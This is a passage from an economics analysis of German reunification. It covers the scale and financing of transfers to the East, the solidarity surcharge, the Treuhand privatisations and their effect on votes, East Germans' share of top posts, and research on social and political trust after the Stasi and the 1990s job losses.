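The last figure, from Enenkel and Rösel, is higher partly because it covers more years and adjusts for inflation. It equals more than a quarter of the East's output over that period. The ifo Institute expected annual net transfers to fall slowly, from almost €75 billion in 2011 to €63 billion in 2020. Adding five more years of transfers at those levels would bring ifo's total to a little over €1.9 trillion by the end of 2018, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

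Holtemöller and Altemeyer-Bartscher (2014), in *Auf welche Frage sind zwei Billionen die Antwort?*, consider a net total of nearly €2 trillion in transfers to eastern Germany plausible but almost useless, because there is no sensible sum to compare it with. They point out that western lorries also use eastern motorways, and that any region with many retired people draws more from the pension system than it pays in. They suggest asking instead whether each programme reached its goal and whether a cheaper one would have done so.

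The estimates agree better on where the money went. Social spending made up 65 percent of ifo's gross total, or €2.2 trillion of €3.4 trillion. Sinn puts social security at more than half of public transfers in 1999 and infrastructure at 12 percent. For 2003, Enenkel and Rösel give 45 percent for social transfers, 21 percent for grants that even out the budgets of rich and poor states, 13 percent for infrastructure and 9 percent for business support. Even by the 2003 estimate, which has the lowest social share, Germany spent more than three times as much on social transfers as on infrastructure.

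### Who paid

At first the government borrowed. A large part of Germany's public debt of €1,518 billion at the end of 2008 came from unification, according to Zinsmeister's *Die Finanzierung der deutschen Einheit*. Some of it was old GDR debt and some was new borrowing for the recovery. In 1995 the government gathered €171 billion of these debts in a special fund to pay them off. The Eastern states and municipalities had practically no debt in 1990, but by 1998 they owed more per head than their Western counterparts.

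When the government extended the Western pension and unemployment systems to the East, social insurance contributions from Western employees and employers covered the shortfall, and the unemployment insurance rate rose from 4.3 to 6.8 percent of pay in 1991. Civil servants and most self-employed people did not contribute, and high earners contributed only on income up to a ceiling. The higher rates also made labour more expensive throughout the country, including in the East, where many firms already could not afford their workers.

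The best-known payment is the solidarity surcharge, an extra 5.5 percent on income and corporate tax bills that the government has levied continuously since 1995. The revenue isn't reserved for the East. From 1995 to 2019, the surcharge raised about €87 billion more than the federal government spent under the Solidarity Pacts, the main aid programmes for the Eastern states, according to the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW, 2020). The pacts ended in 2019, and since 2021 about nine in ten income taxpayers have no longer paid the surcharge.

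Six politicians from the Free Democrats, a pro-market party, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the rest of the solidarity surcharge. Their case depended on whether unification still cost the federal government anything extra. *Time Frame for the Further Reduction of the Solidarity Surcharge 1995* (ifo, 2020) estimates the extra cost at €12 billion for 2020, falling only to €11.2 billion by 2030. The DIW estimated about €13 billion a year, including €8 billion due to low pension contributions in the East.

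Reint Gropp, who heads an economic institute in Halle and gave expert evidence to the court, disputed the DIW's reasoning in a comment published by the IWH (2024). He accepted that pension contributions are low because more than two million people, mostly of working age, left the East. But he argued that those people now pay their contributions in the West, so money has to move between regions and the federal government needs no extra tax. In *Solidaritätszuschlag abschaffen, Spitzensteuersätze erhöhen*, Bach (2024) thought the burdens were real but that ordinary taxes could cover them.

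Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the solidarity surcharge on 26 March 2025 (Crellin, *German top court upholds reunification solidarity tax*, 2025). The judges found that the extra financial need created by reunification had not clearly ended. But they said that the state may not levy such a tax for ever and that lawmakers must keep checking whether the need remains (PwC, *Federal Constitutional Court confirms solidarity surcharge*, 2025). In July 2026 the business council of the governing Christian Democrats was still demanding the surcharge's full abolition (ntv, *CDU-Wirtschaftsrat fordert komplettes Soli-Aus*, 2026).

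### A formula for the burden

A short formula shows what drives the cost of bringing a poorer population up to a richer one's standard. Suppose each payer produces an income of 1, and each recipient produces a smaller income, *y*. The payers want every recipient to live on *t*. Each recipient then needs *t* − *y* from outside. With *n* recipients for every payer, the cost per payer, as a share of payers' average income, is:

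*b* = *n* × (*t* − *y*)

In 1991 the East had about 16 million people and the West about 64 million, so *n* was 0.25. *y* is less certain. In an interview with DIW Berlin (2025), the economist Kristina van Deuverden put Eastern economic strength at unification at about half the Western level if all of Berlin counts as the East, and about a third if Berlin is left out. A *y* of 0.42 lies between the two. According to Enenkel and Rösel, disposable income per person in the East was about 60 percent of the Western level in 1991–92, which gives *t*.

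| | *n* | *t* | *y* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, with actual Eastern incomes | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| 1991, with full Western incomes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 14.5% |
| 1999, with actual Eastern spending | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 6.7% |

The first result is close to what happened. By Dornbusch and Wolf's figures, the East used about DM 340 billion of goods and services in 1991 and produced DM 196 billion. Transfers covered most of the DM 144 billion gap, which was about 5.5 percent of Western output (roughly DM 2,600 billion). *Öffentliche Transferleistungen zur Finanzierung der deutschen Einheit* gives total transfers of DM 886 billion for 1991 to 1995, or about 6 percent of Western output a year. But the formula is sensitive to *y*. If Eastern output was a third of the Western level, *b* rises to 6.7 percent, and if it was half, *b* falls to 2.5 percent.

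Immediate income equality would have cost Westerners about a seventh of their income. They could afford a partial version because there were four of them for every Easterner. Korea would start with about one Northerner for every two Southerners, twice the German ratio, and the North's low output would raise the cost further.

The row for 1999 uses Sinn's data for all Eastern spending, including investment. The comparable figure for 1991 is 5.5 percent, calculated from Dornbusch and Wolf's data. Between those years Eastern output rose by DM 240 billion, but spending rose by about DM 310 billion. In 1999 a third of the money spent in the East still came from the West. About two thirds of this inflow was public money, which equaled 4.5 percent of Western output, and the rest was private capital.

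The formula treats *y* as fixed, whatever value of *t* the payers choose. If generous support leads people to work less, the burden grows both because *t* rises and because *y* falls.

### What converged and what stalled

Household incomes converged fastest. By the late 1990s the average Eastern household had more than 80 percent of the Western net income, and at least 90 percent once Sinn allowed for cheaper housing. Pensions rose higher still, and in 1998 Eastern households received 111 percent of the Western pension, partly because more women had worked in the GDR and partly because the government had converted GDR pension claims generously.

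Within ten years the state and the utilities had repaved nearly all the streets, renewed the power, water and sewage systems and built new motorways. By Burda's figures, public and private investment totalled €1.2 trillion between 1991 and 2002, with about two thirds going into buildings and only a third into equipment. Investment in equipment per person of working age was clearly above the Western level only from 1994 to 1996, and by 1998 it had fallen to 90 percent of that level. Sinn found this alarming because renovated town centres, unlike machines, mostly don't raise workers' output.

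Röhl (2025) reports in *Konvergenz Ostdeutschland* that East German productivity rose quickly until 1996, stalled until about 2003 and has gained slowly since, leaving a gap of 16 percent with the West. Sinn had measured output per person of working age, which also falls when fewer people have jobs, and found it stuck at 59 percent of the Western level from 1996. He saw no upward trend in 2000, but Röhl's figures show productivity rising again a few years later. Burda was more impressed, calculating that the East had closed more than half of the gap in output per head in fifteen years, less than half the time a standard estimate of regional convergence would predict.

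The newest figures are less encouraging. The East's economic level has been just under 80 percent of the West's for five years, according to the German Economic Institute (IW 2026). Enenkel and Rösel (2022) found that Eastern pay was still about a fifth lower than Western pay. Kerl (2026) reported in *Einheit* that the gap in household incomes has recently widened again.

Enenkel and Rösel blame part of the stall on where the subsidies went. The main business support programme paid for new manufacturing equipment. In the 1960s the GDR had placed much of its industry in small and medium-sized towns, so these towns received more support per worker than Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden. Meanwhile the German economy was shifting towards services, which do best in large cities. Martin Gornig reported in DIW Berlin's *DIW Wochenbericht* (2025) that the productivity gap between city and country had replaced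 the old one between West and East. Van Deuverden found in *Fiscal Capacity of German Federal States* (2025) that the Eastern states have also closed much of the gap with the weaker Western ones. A rural district in Thuringia now has much the same problem as one in the Saarland, a poor state in the far west. Full equality with the Western average may be beyond the reach of any regional policy.

### The caring hand that cripples

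Eastern unemployment was still very high in 2006, when Dennis Snower and Christian Merkl argued in *The Caring Hand that Cripples* that the East was in trouble because of the help it had received. They named three causes. The first was bargaining by proxy, in which Western unions and employers negotiated Eastern wages. The second was Western welfare benefits, which were high enough to make low-paid work unattractive. The third was persistence, meaning that people out of work one year were likely to be out of work the next.

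Unemployment can stay high long after a temporary shock if something makes jobless people harder to hire. Suppose 4 percent of people with jobs lose them each year and 16 percent of the unemployed find one. Unemployment settles when as many people find jobs as lose them, at 4 / (4 + 16), or 20 percent. If 32 percent of the unemployed found work each year, it would settle at 11 percent.

Snower and Merkl pointed out that labour costs had been falling relative to productivity since the early 1990s without reviving employment. They concluded that people had fallen into traps that keep employment low even after the original cause has weakened.

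Low skills can become a trap because people out of work lose practice and do not learn new methods. Employers then offer them only jobs that pay little more than benefits, so the unemployed gain little from training. Firms that cannot find skilled applicants have less reason to create skilled jobs, which leaves even fewer openings for people considering training.

An ageing workforce has a similar effect. A firm that trains a 55-year-old has about ten years to recover the cost, compared with about forty for a school-leaver. As young people left for the West, firms had less reason to invest in those who stayed, which encouraged more young people to leave.

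High wages also led firms to buy machines that need few workers and to train a small staff to run them. When wages later fall relative to output, firms already own the machines and have no reason to replace them with people. If the machines are partly idle, a factory can meet new orders by running them for longer, so growth brings less investment and fewer jobs than usual.

The last trap comes from the loss of firms that sold outside the region. The transfers kept up local spending, which can support building firms, shops and restaurants, but these cannot employ everyone who lost a job when a steelworks closed. They also cannot easily use steelworkers' skills, and a new steel firm has little reason to open there once the industry's suppliers and customers have gone.

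The evidence for these traps is uneven. Many Eastern industries had more capital per worker than their Western counterparts but produced less, which fits the traps about machinery. Sinn doubts that idle capacity was the reason, because firms that sell on world markets can normally sell all they make at the going price. He blames subsidies that made it profitable to own machinery for its own sake. The commuting study by Fuchs-Schündeln and Izem casts some doubt on the skills trap because it found most Eastern skills usable, but it provides less evidence about people who had been out of work for years.

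### Was it the support or the wages?

Unemployment in eastern Germany fell from almost 20 percent in 2005 to about 6.5 percent in 2019. According to a preface to the Institut für Weltwirtschaft collection, Merkl and Snower had built a model in which policy could do little once people were trapped in unemployment. They thought only deep and broad reforms would help. The fall in unemployment is evidence against their view, unless Germany had carried out such reforms.

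In January 2005 the German government abolished the benefit that had paid the long-term unemployed a share of their old wage with no time limit, and moved them to a flat minimum. Snower and Merkl's argument implies that this should have helped reduce unemployment. But the reform applied to the whole country, and Western unemployment also halved, to a little under 5 percent, during years when German exports boomed. These totals therefore don't show how much effect the benefit cut had.

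Part of the decline in Eastern unemployment required no new jobs. Older people who had been unemployed for years reached pension age, while the small generation born after 1990 began to look for work from about 2010. This fits the trap argument quite well, since many of the long-term unemployed stayed out of work until they retired.

The transfers as a whole can hardly have been the obstacle, since unemployment fell by two thirds while they were still running at tens of billions of euros a year. Much of the money went to pensions, which do not stop retired people from looking for work. The argument can apply only to benefits for people of working age and to early retirement.

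Wages explain the original collapse better than benefits do. Most Eastern firms were already losing money in the autumn of 1990, before long-term benefits could have changed anyone's habits. Snower and Merkl would partly agree, because bargaining by proxy also led to wages that were too high. They differ from Sinn over what happened next. They took the weak response of employment to falling labour costs as a sign that wages alone could not explain the slump. But costs had fallen from a very high peak, and a firm that still loses money on each worker doesn't hire just because it loses less. Employment began to recover around 2006, which suggests that lower labour costs worked slowly. On this evidence, high wages caused most of the job losses, and benefits probably lengthened unemployment by an amount that nobody has measured well.

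Two other papers in the Kiel collection attribute the slow recovery to causes other than the support. In Burda's model, recovery is slow because moving capital and people is costly and takes time under any policy. Harald Uhlig argues that firms and workers gain from being near other firms and workers, so a region that has lost many of both keeps losing them. If Uhlig is right, cutting benefits in a half-empty industrial town would have sent more of its people to Munich or Hamburg without bringing in an employer.

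## Who came to own the firms and run the offices?

By 1995 West Germans held majority stakes in 45 percent of the firms the Treuhand had sold, and those firms had employed more than half of the workers. Westerners also took over many leading posts in the East's ministries, courts and universities. The agency chose reasonably well which firms to sell, and firms with Western owners lasted somewhat longer than others. Many East Germans nevertheless thought the sales were unfair, and in 1994 the successor to the old ruling party gained votes where the agency had sold or closed more local firms.

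### How the Treuhand worked

The last communist government founded the Treuhand in March 1990, and the freely elected parliament, the Volkskammer, soon gave it a new mandate. The preamble of the *Gesetz zur Privatisierung und Reorganisation des volkseigenen Vermögens* (1990), passed on 17 June, set the aims of cutting back the state's business activity as quickly and as far as possible and making as many firms as possible competitive to secure jobs. Savers whose larger deposits had converted at two to one might one day receive shares in the people's property, an idea that resembles current proposals to share ownership of AI. They never received any because the Treuhand ended with nothing to distribute.

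The Treuhand took over firms with about 4 million employees, nearly half of the Eastern workforce. *Investing Foreigners in Eastern Germany* (Allen 2023) counts 8,500 firms at the start, while *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk 2023) counts more than 10,000 in July 1990. The number grew as the agency split up the *Kombinate*, and its register eventually listed 12,874 firms.

Each firm had to draw up an opening balance sheet and a business plan. A committee of auditors, finance managers and bankers, paid by the Federal Ministry of Finance, then graded the larger firms from 1 to 6. A 1 meant a firm was profitable and needed no restructuring, and a 6 meant it could not survive even with restructuring. The board usually followed the committee's advice.

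The Berlin headquarters handled most firms with more than 1,500 employees, and fifteen branch offices handled the smaller ones without standard grades. Headquarters needed about 2,000 experienced specialists within a couple of months, when even a major West German bank had no more than 25 people who knew about privatisation. It hired recent graduates and managers close to retirement. Almost all its executives came from West German companies.

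The Treuhand negotiated directly with investors, while some other countries leaving communism auctioned their firms or gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Besides a price, the Treuhand asked for binding pledges to keep a certain number of jobs and invest a certain sum. In return it often wrote off debts, paid grants and took on the cost of cleaning up pollution, and this help was frequently worth more than the price. It therefore sold some firms for a symbolic DM 1.

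When the Treuhand closed on 31 December 1994, it had sold almost 60 percent of its firms and shut about 30 percent. The rest had gone to local councils or back to owners whom the Nazis or the GDR had expropriated. The agency had lost DM 256 billion, or about DM 64,000 for every employee it had taken over, and only about a third of the jobs were left.

Critics wanted the agency to modernise firms before selling them. Social Democrats complained in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Treuhandgesetzes* that at most 10 percent of its spending went on modernisation. Bündnis 90/The Greens objected in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Sanierung und Reorganisation des Treuhandvermögens* (1991) that the law provided too little democratic control over such a powerful body. Wolf (2024) blames the extent of the industrial collapse on how Germany privatised,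 because official ratings before the sales had classed about 70 percent of Eastern manufacturing as viable.

That figure is far above the 8 percent of industrial workers whom Akerlof and colleagues found in viable firms, probably because the official ratings allowed for restructuring. Somebody would have had to pay for the restructuring while the firms kept losing money.

### Did it sell the right firms?

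Mergele and colleagues combined the Treuhand's register with surveys of its firms, the committee's grades, sales contracts and later company records. They measured each firm's initial productivity as revenue per worker. For 2,566 of the privatised firms, they could also trace the owners and see whether the firm was still operating up to twenty years later. The journal version, *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Lubczyk and Hennicke, 2025), reports the same main findings.

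The Treuhand sold fewer than 40 percent of the least productive firms and about 70 percent of the most productive. Among the firms it sold, the least productive took about 29 months to find a buyer and the most productive about 24. Within the same industry and state, a firm with twice the revenue per worker was about 5 percentage points more likely to be sold. Buyers also paid higher prices for more productive firms and pledged more jobs and investment.

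Firms with better grades were also more likely to be sold. About 80 percent of those with the best grade found a buyer, compared with half of those with the worst, a striking share for firms the Treuhand's experts had thought beyond saving. Mergele and colleagues take the difference between grades as evidence that the agency's screening worked, though buyers could have seen the same strengths in a firm as the committee did.

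To judge the agency's choices, the economists trained a computer model to predict from a firm's early records whether it would survive ten years. They trained it on the firms the Treuhand had sold, applied it to those the Treuhand had closed, and estimated how other selections of the same size would have turned out.

| Firms sold | Still operating after ten years |
|---|---|
| The Treuhand's choice, actual survival | 67% |
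| The Treuhand's choice, as the model predicts | 71% |
| The firms with the highest revenue per worker | 72% |
| The firms with the best prospects in hindsight | 97% |
| The firms with the worst prospects in hindsight | 56% |

The Treuhand thus did about as well as if it had ranked firms by revenue per worker. Lubczyk gave it a 3, or "satisfactory", in a statement from his institute, RFBerlin (2025), and estimated that the best selection could have saved almost 300,000 more jobs. Nobody could have made that selection at the time, because it relies on knowing which firms survived. The model may also overestimate the closed firms' prospects, because it was trained only on firms that had found a buyer, and investors may have turned the others down for reasons missing from the records.

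Headquarters chose better than a simple ranking by productivity would have, and the branch offices chose worse than that ranking. Headquarters had more staff, more money and the committee's grades. It also handled the larger firms, so differences between the firms may explain part of the gap.

### Who bought them

In 1995 East Germans majority-owned 48 percent of the privatised firms, West Germans 45 percent and foreigners 7 percent, although the Treuhand had set up offices in New York and Tokyo to attract buyers. Weighting firms by their original revenue raises the West German share to 60 percent. The true share is probably higher, because Mergele and colleagues counted owners based anywhere in Berlin as Eastern and could not always identify who owned a local holding company.

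Western and Eastern buyers were about equally likely to get firms in the lower half of the productivity ranking. Near the top, the Western share rose and the Eastern share fell. For equally productive firms, West Germans also paid more and promised more jobs and investment than East Germans. West Germans could borrow against property they already owned and knew how to run a business in a market, while few East Germans had any capital.

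East German officials did not become oligarchs either. The twenty largest owners of former Treuhand firms controlled 8 percent of the jobs, whereas in a comparable study of Russia, 22 oligarchs controlled 42 percent.

Many East Germans believed that Western companies had bought their Eastern rivals to close them. The best-known case is the potash mine in Bischofferode, Thuringia. The Treuhand merged it with a Western competitor based 30 kilometres away, which shut it despite a hunger strike by the miners. If this had been common, Western-owned firms would have closed sooner than others. After five years, however, they were about as likely to be operating as other firms with the same initial productivity. They were 4 percentage points more likely to be operating after ten years, and 9 points more likely after twenty.

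Such purchases are therefore unlikely to have been a general pattern, but this doesn't rule out individual cases. The comparison uses owners recorded in 1995, so it probably misses firms that a buyer had already closed by then. Survival also did little to protect jobs. Five years after the Treuhand closed, the firms it had sold employed on average about a third as many people as at the start, counting closed firms as zero. Western-owned firms did no better on this measure.

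The sales also added to a lasting gap in wealth. Older studies cited by Mergele and colleagues found that Western households owned about twice as much as Eastern ones, and a 2025 federal report to the Bundestag still described Eastern wealth as lower. East Germans had started with far less, but the most valuable firms mostly went to Western owners, and so did the profits.

### The vote of 1994

After 1989 the GDR's ruling party renamed itself the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS) and kept running in elections. Its share of the Eastern vote rose from about 11 percent in December 1990 to almost 20 percent in October 1994. *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the Treuhand contributed to this rise.

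The economists compared 1,438 municipalities that had at least one Treuhand firm. Suppose the PDS gained 9 points in a town where the agency had sold every firm and 7.5 points in a town where it had returned every firm to its former owners. The effect of the sales would be 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the towns, such as an old socialist tradition. They also allowed for different trends in each state and in towns of different sizes.

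Sales raised the PDS vote by an estimated 1.5 points, and closures had a similar effect. A typical difference between municipalities in the share of firms sold corresponded to 0.58 points, so the Treuhand accounts for only a small part of the party's recovery. A rough calculation from the same estimates suggests that if the agency had returned every firm to its former owners, the PDS would have gained only about 1.2 points less in 1994. The effect had disappeared by the 1998 election, perhaps because the agency had closed and its successor had been given a deliberately dull name.

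The method works only if the party's vote would otherwise have changed in the same way in all these places. In the basic version, the vote had already changed somewhat differently across them during 1990, before most of the sales. When the economists added controls such as distance from the old border and pre-war support for the Communists, these early differences were no longer statistically significant, and the 1994 effect remained.

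Hager and colleagues think unfairness explains why privatization affected the PDS vote. They did not know who had bought each firm, so they separated management buyouts, in which a firm's own staff bought it, from all other sales, which went largely to Westerners. Only the other sales had a measurable effect on the PDS vote. The effect was no stronger around Halle, where the local Treuhand branch was notorious for corruption, or in places that had lost more jobs. In a 1994 survey, 63 percent of East Germans agreed that West Germans had conquered the GDR in a colonial style.

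Staff mostly bought small firms, however, and selling a small workshop would have caused less anger than selling a town's main factory, whoever the buyer was. Unfairness is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of firm size. Job loss did harm attitudes in other ways. *Trust we lost* (Kellermann 2024) found lower trust among people who lost their jobs in the Treuhand's layoffs.

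Hennicke and Mergele worked on both studies, and the findings are compatible. An agency that looks for the strongest buyer will usually sell to people who already have capital and experience, and in 1990 nearly all such people were Western. In Greifswald, the director and the technical manager of a meat plant wanted to buy it and had a bank's approval for the loan, but the Treuhand sold it to a West German. That buyer may well have been the better choice for the plant's survival. Even so, the two managers lost control of a firm they knew thoroughly to someone chosen by an agency that neither they nor their neighbours could vote out.

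### Who took over the posts

Few of the East's officials and judges had studied the West German law they now had to apply. Western states lent staff to the new Eastern ministries and courts, and many stayed. Westerners who went received extra pay, popularly called the *Buschzulage*, or bush allowance.

The change was most drastic in the universities. *A Missed Opportunity?* (Bindler, Boelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that eastern universities kept almost all their scientists and engineers but only about 10 percent of their social science staff, whose subjects had been closest to the ruling party's ideology. The paper uses records of every professor in Germany in 1998. The East's new social science professors were younger than their colleagues in the sciences, and most had qualified in the West.

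So many posts opened at once that universities could have hired a different mix of people. They recruited from a wider range of Western departments than usual, and Bindler and colleagues take this as a sign that universities accepted weaker candidates. Yet women's share did not rise relative to the sciences, although enough women were qualified for universities to appoint at least twice as many. The department where someone qualified is only a rough guide to ability, so the evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on who got the jobs.

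Those appointments also kept the posts filled for a generation, since someone who became a professor at 40 in 1993 could stay until about 2018. From 2018 to 2024 the share of East Germans in Germany's top positions rose from 10.9 to 12.1 percent, with the clearest gains in universities and public administration, according to Leipziger Zeitung's *New Elite Monitor from Leipzig* (2026). The share fell slightly in business, culture and security. The table adds figures from *Der lange Weg nach oben* (2022) and from the federal government's answers in the Bundestag's *Repräsentationslücke Ostdeutscher* (2026).

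| Posts | Held by East Germans |
|---|---|
| Top positions in Germany, 2024 | 12.1% |
| Heads of department in federal ministries, 2025 | 8.8% |
| Judges at the highest federal courts, 2025 | 8.8% |
| Presidents of these courts and the Constitutional Court, 2025 | none |
| Top positions within the eastern states, 2022 | 26% |

East Germans make up almost 20 percent of Germany's population and over 80 percent of the population of the eastern states. The figures depend on who counts as East German. The East German share of federal judges rises to 18.8 percent if judges are classified by the state to which they are officially assigned instead of by birthplace.

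The Leipzig researchers found only partial support for the common view that the gap will close as the Westerners appointed in the 1990s retire. Vogel (2025), in *Ende zweier Ungleichheiten?*, found that younger East Germans are catching up in ordinary management posts but not in the top ones, where networks and ideas about a suitable career still put them at a disadvantage. In the Elitenmonitor's *Elitensurvey 2023* (2024), the 685 leaders questioned named only migrants and women more often than East Germans as groups missing from the top. But very few leaders or members of the public want a quota for East Germans, so the researchers suggest smaller steps, such as secondments to leadership posts and more federal agencies in the East.

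## What happened to trust in other people and in the state?

Soon after reunification, East Germans were less likely than West Germans to trust other people, the courts or parliament. By 2002 their confidence in the courts and parliament had moved much closer to the Western level, but their trust in other people had hardly risen. Researchers offer two main explanations for the low trust: the East German dictatorship spent forty years recruiting people to inform on their friends and colleagues, and the upheaval after 1990 cost millions of people their jobs. Both seem to have reduced trust. Knowing which had the larger effect would help in predicting the effects of later shocks, because mass job loss can also happen in a country that has never had a secret police.

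### Questions and games

Social trust is the belief that one can rely on most people. Political trust is confidence in parties, courts and government. A person can have one without the other, for example by trusting a neighbour with a house key but not trusting politicians to tell the truth.

Rainer and Siedler (2006), in *Does Democracy Foster Trust?*, used the German General Social Survey, which surveys a new sample of adults every two years. In 1991 and 2002, respondents said whether one can trust most people or can't be careful enough. Rainer and Siedler counted only those who chose trust as trusting, so they treated "it depends" as distrust. For political trust, respondents rated institutions from 1 to 7 in 1994 and 2002, and a rating of 5 or more counted as trust.

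| Trust in | How far the East was behind at first | Share of the gap closed by 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 11 points (1991) | 26% |
| The legal system | 20 points (1994) | 49% |
| Parliament | 12 points (1994) | 37% |

At that pace, the gap in social trust would take about 42 years to close (11 / 0.26). That estimate may be too optimistic, because the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

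People risk nothing by saying in a survey that they trust others, so economists also watch what people do with money. In a trust game, one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenter increases the sum, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues built games of this kind into representative surveys in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory* (2002). According to Rainer and Siedler, people who said they trusted others also acted that way in the game, so survey answers seem to be some guide to behaviour.

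*Types and patterns* (Ockenfels and Weimann, 1999) uses two other games to compare students in the Eastern city of Magdeburg with students in Bonn and Bochum in the West. In one, the solidarity game, each of three players had a two-in-three chance of winning DM 10. Before the draw, the players wrote down how much they would give to anyone who lost if they won. If there was only one loser, Western students offered DM 2.46 on average and Eastern students DM 1.62. Nearly half of the Eastern students offered nothing, compared with about a fifth of the Western students.

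The other game tested cooperation. Each of five players had ten tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Each token kept earned its owner 0.6 units of play money, while each token in the pot earned every player 0.2 units, or 1 unit in all. The group earned the most if everyone put in everything, but each player earned the most by keeping everything. The Eastern students put in much less than the Western students. When the experimenters later grouped the more cooperative players together, Westerners in those groups put in 40 percent of their tokens and Easterners 21 percent.

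These results went against a common belief in Germany that people in the East had kept a stronger sense of solidarity. But Ockenfels and Weimann didn't conclude that the Eastern students were less fair. They had also asked players how much they expected others to give. The Easterners guessed DM 1.60 and the Westerners DM 2.47, and both guesses were almost exactly right, so each group seems to have followed its own idea of normal behaviour.

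The sample was far from ideal because the Eastern group in the solidarity game had twice the Western group's share of economics students, who tend to give less. The gap in giving between East and West remained among the other students, but among economics students it could have been chance.

*Still different after all these years* (Brosig-Koch, Helbach and colleagues, 2011) found that East Germans still showed consistently less solidarity than West Germans, with no convergence in twenty years. A 2010 version of the paper dates the two rounds of the experiment to 1995 and 2009. Most participants in such experiments are students, and a 22-year-old student in 2009 was a toddler when the Wall opened. If the players were that young, they must have learned the behaviour from parents and teachers, or from growing up in the East of the 1990s, since their own memories of the dictatorship can't explain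 it.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Every adult in the East in 1990 had lived through the dictatorship and was about to live through the upheaval, so either could explain a gap between East and West. Ockenfels and Weimann suggested that shortages in the GDR may have taught people to help family and friends but not strangers, or that people may have decided after unification that selfishness was normal in a market economy.

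The data also lack a baseline from before the economic disruption. Rainer and Siedler treat the 1991 gap in social trust as the legacy of communism, but by then two million East Germans were already on short-time work. Their first figures on trust in courts and parliament are from 1994, when the Treuhand had almost finished its work.

Comparing the same people over time helps a little. Heineck and Süssmuth's *A Different Look at Lenin's Legacy* (2010) starts from a model in which people respond both to present incentives and to values inherited from earlier generations. The journal version draws on two rounds of interviews with the same people. East Germans remained less trusting than West Germans and less inclined to see others as cooperative. They had also been more willing to take risks, but that difference had recently vanished. Twenty years under the same institutions evidently changed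 some attitudes but not others.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann raised a more basic objection in 2020. They showed that East and West already differed before the division, and that the roughly 2.7 million people who left the GDR between 1949 and the building of the Wall in 1961 were not a random selection. If trusting people were more likely to leave, the East would have become less trusting even if the dictatorship had changed nobody's attitudes.

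Using data from the Socio-Economic Panel, Varela dos Santos (2026), in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Communism on Trust*, found that the East–West gap remained when she left out people who had migrated and when she compared people whose parents had similar schooling. This is a master's thesis, and neither check can show how much people trusted each other in 1930. Its trust data run to 2023, and it puts the gap at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That gap is modest, and many East Germans are more trusting than the average West German.

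The thesis also found that the gap was largest for people who had lived in the GDR in early adolescence, and smaller for those who had friends or relatives in the West. Exposure to the socialist school system made no measurable difference. Even people born in the East after 1989 trusted less, apparently because their mothers did.

Comparing East Germans with one another is the better way around Becker, Mergele and Woessmann's objection. Researchers have done this to study both the Stasi's informers and the Treuhand's job losses.

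### Counties with more informers

In the 1980s the Stasi listed about 142,000 unofficial informers, nearly one in a hundred East Germans. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on the people around them. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether people from counties with more informers trusted others less after 1990.

Comparing places with many informers to places with few could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already suspicious of the regime. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. The GDR decided almost everything in Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices ran surveillance in their own way, some more zealously than others, so these counties could be much alike except for the number of informers. Within such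 pairs, the number of informers was unrelated to pre-war voting, religion or unemployment.

The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, or 190 in a county of 50,000. According to Lichter and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation, about 70 more informers in a county that size, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 of a standard deviation in surveys taken in 2003 and 2008. It also made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote and reduced workers' earnings by €84 a month.

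Surveillance could account for a large part of the gap in trust reported in Varela dos Santos's thesis, but these estimates can't establish that it does. The average county was 2.7 standard deviations above having no informers. Extending the estimate to a GDR without informers would therefore imply that surveillance reduced trust by about 0.27, which is almost the entire gap. However, no county came close to having no informers, and the two figures rest on different questions about trust.

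More informers also meant that people spent more of their working lives unemployed after 1990, by 1.4 percentage points. Some of the lost trust might therefore have come from losing work rather than directly from the Stasi. Lichter and colleagues reply that the damage to civic attitudes came before the economic damage. Their evidence for this must be mainly about political interest and engagement, which the survey tracked from 1990, because it didn't ask about trust in strangers until 2003.

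### People who lost their jobs

Kellermann compared East Germans who had lost a job through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994 with other East Germans of similar age, schooling and income. Those who had lost jobs made up about a fifth of her sample. They were 7 percentage points less likely to say that one can trust people. They were also about 3 points less likely to be interested in politics, 3 points more likely to support no party, and 2 points more likely to prefer a party on the far left or far right. In the mid-1990s they were less likely to feel in control of their own lives.

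The survey asked about trust in 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2018, and the job losers were clearly less trusting only in the first two years. Kellermann's statement that the effects lasted for up to thirty years therefore needs some qualification. The job losers' weaker party ties were hard to see in the 1990s and became more pronounced after 2000. Kellermann suggests that people had by then given up hope of the improvements politicians had promised.

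There is decent evidence that job loss caused the change in political attitudes, rather than less trusting people being more likely to lose their jobs. Kellermann followed people who were in the survey before they were dismissed. Their interest in politics fell slightly within a year, and they became 3 points more likely to support no party. Interest had not fallen among people who would lose their jobs two years later. West Germans who lost their jobs in the same years did not turn away from politics. There is no such test for social trust, because nobody had asked these people about it before 2003.

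She also looked at East Germans who lost their jobs between 2000 and 2004, found no similar effect, and concluded that the Treuhand was to blame rather than unemployment itself. This is the weakest step in the argument. Her estimates for the later job losers are a 3-point fall in political interest and a 4-point rise in the share with no party, about the same as for the Treuhand years, but they are too imprecise to rule out chance. Trust did not fall in the later group, but that estimate is imprecise too. It remains possible that any large wave of layoffs would have weakened people's ties to politics, whether or not a government agency carried it out.

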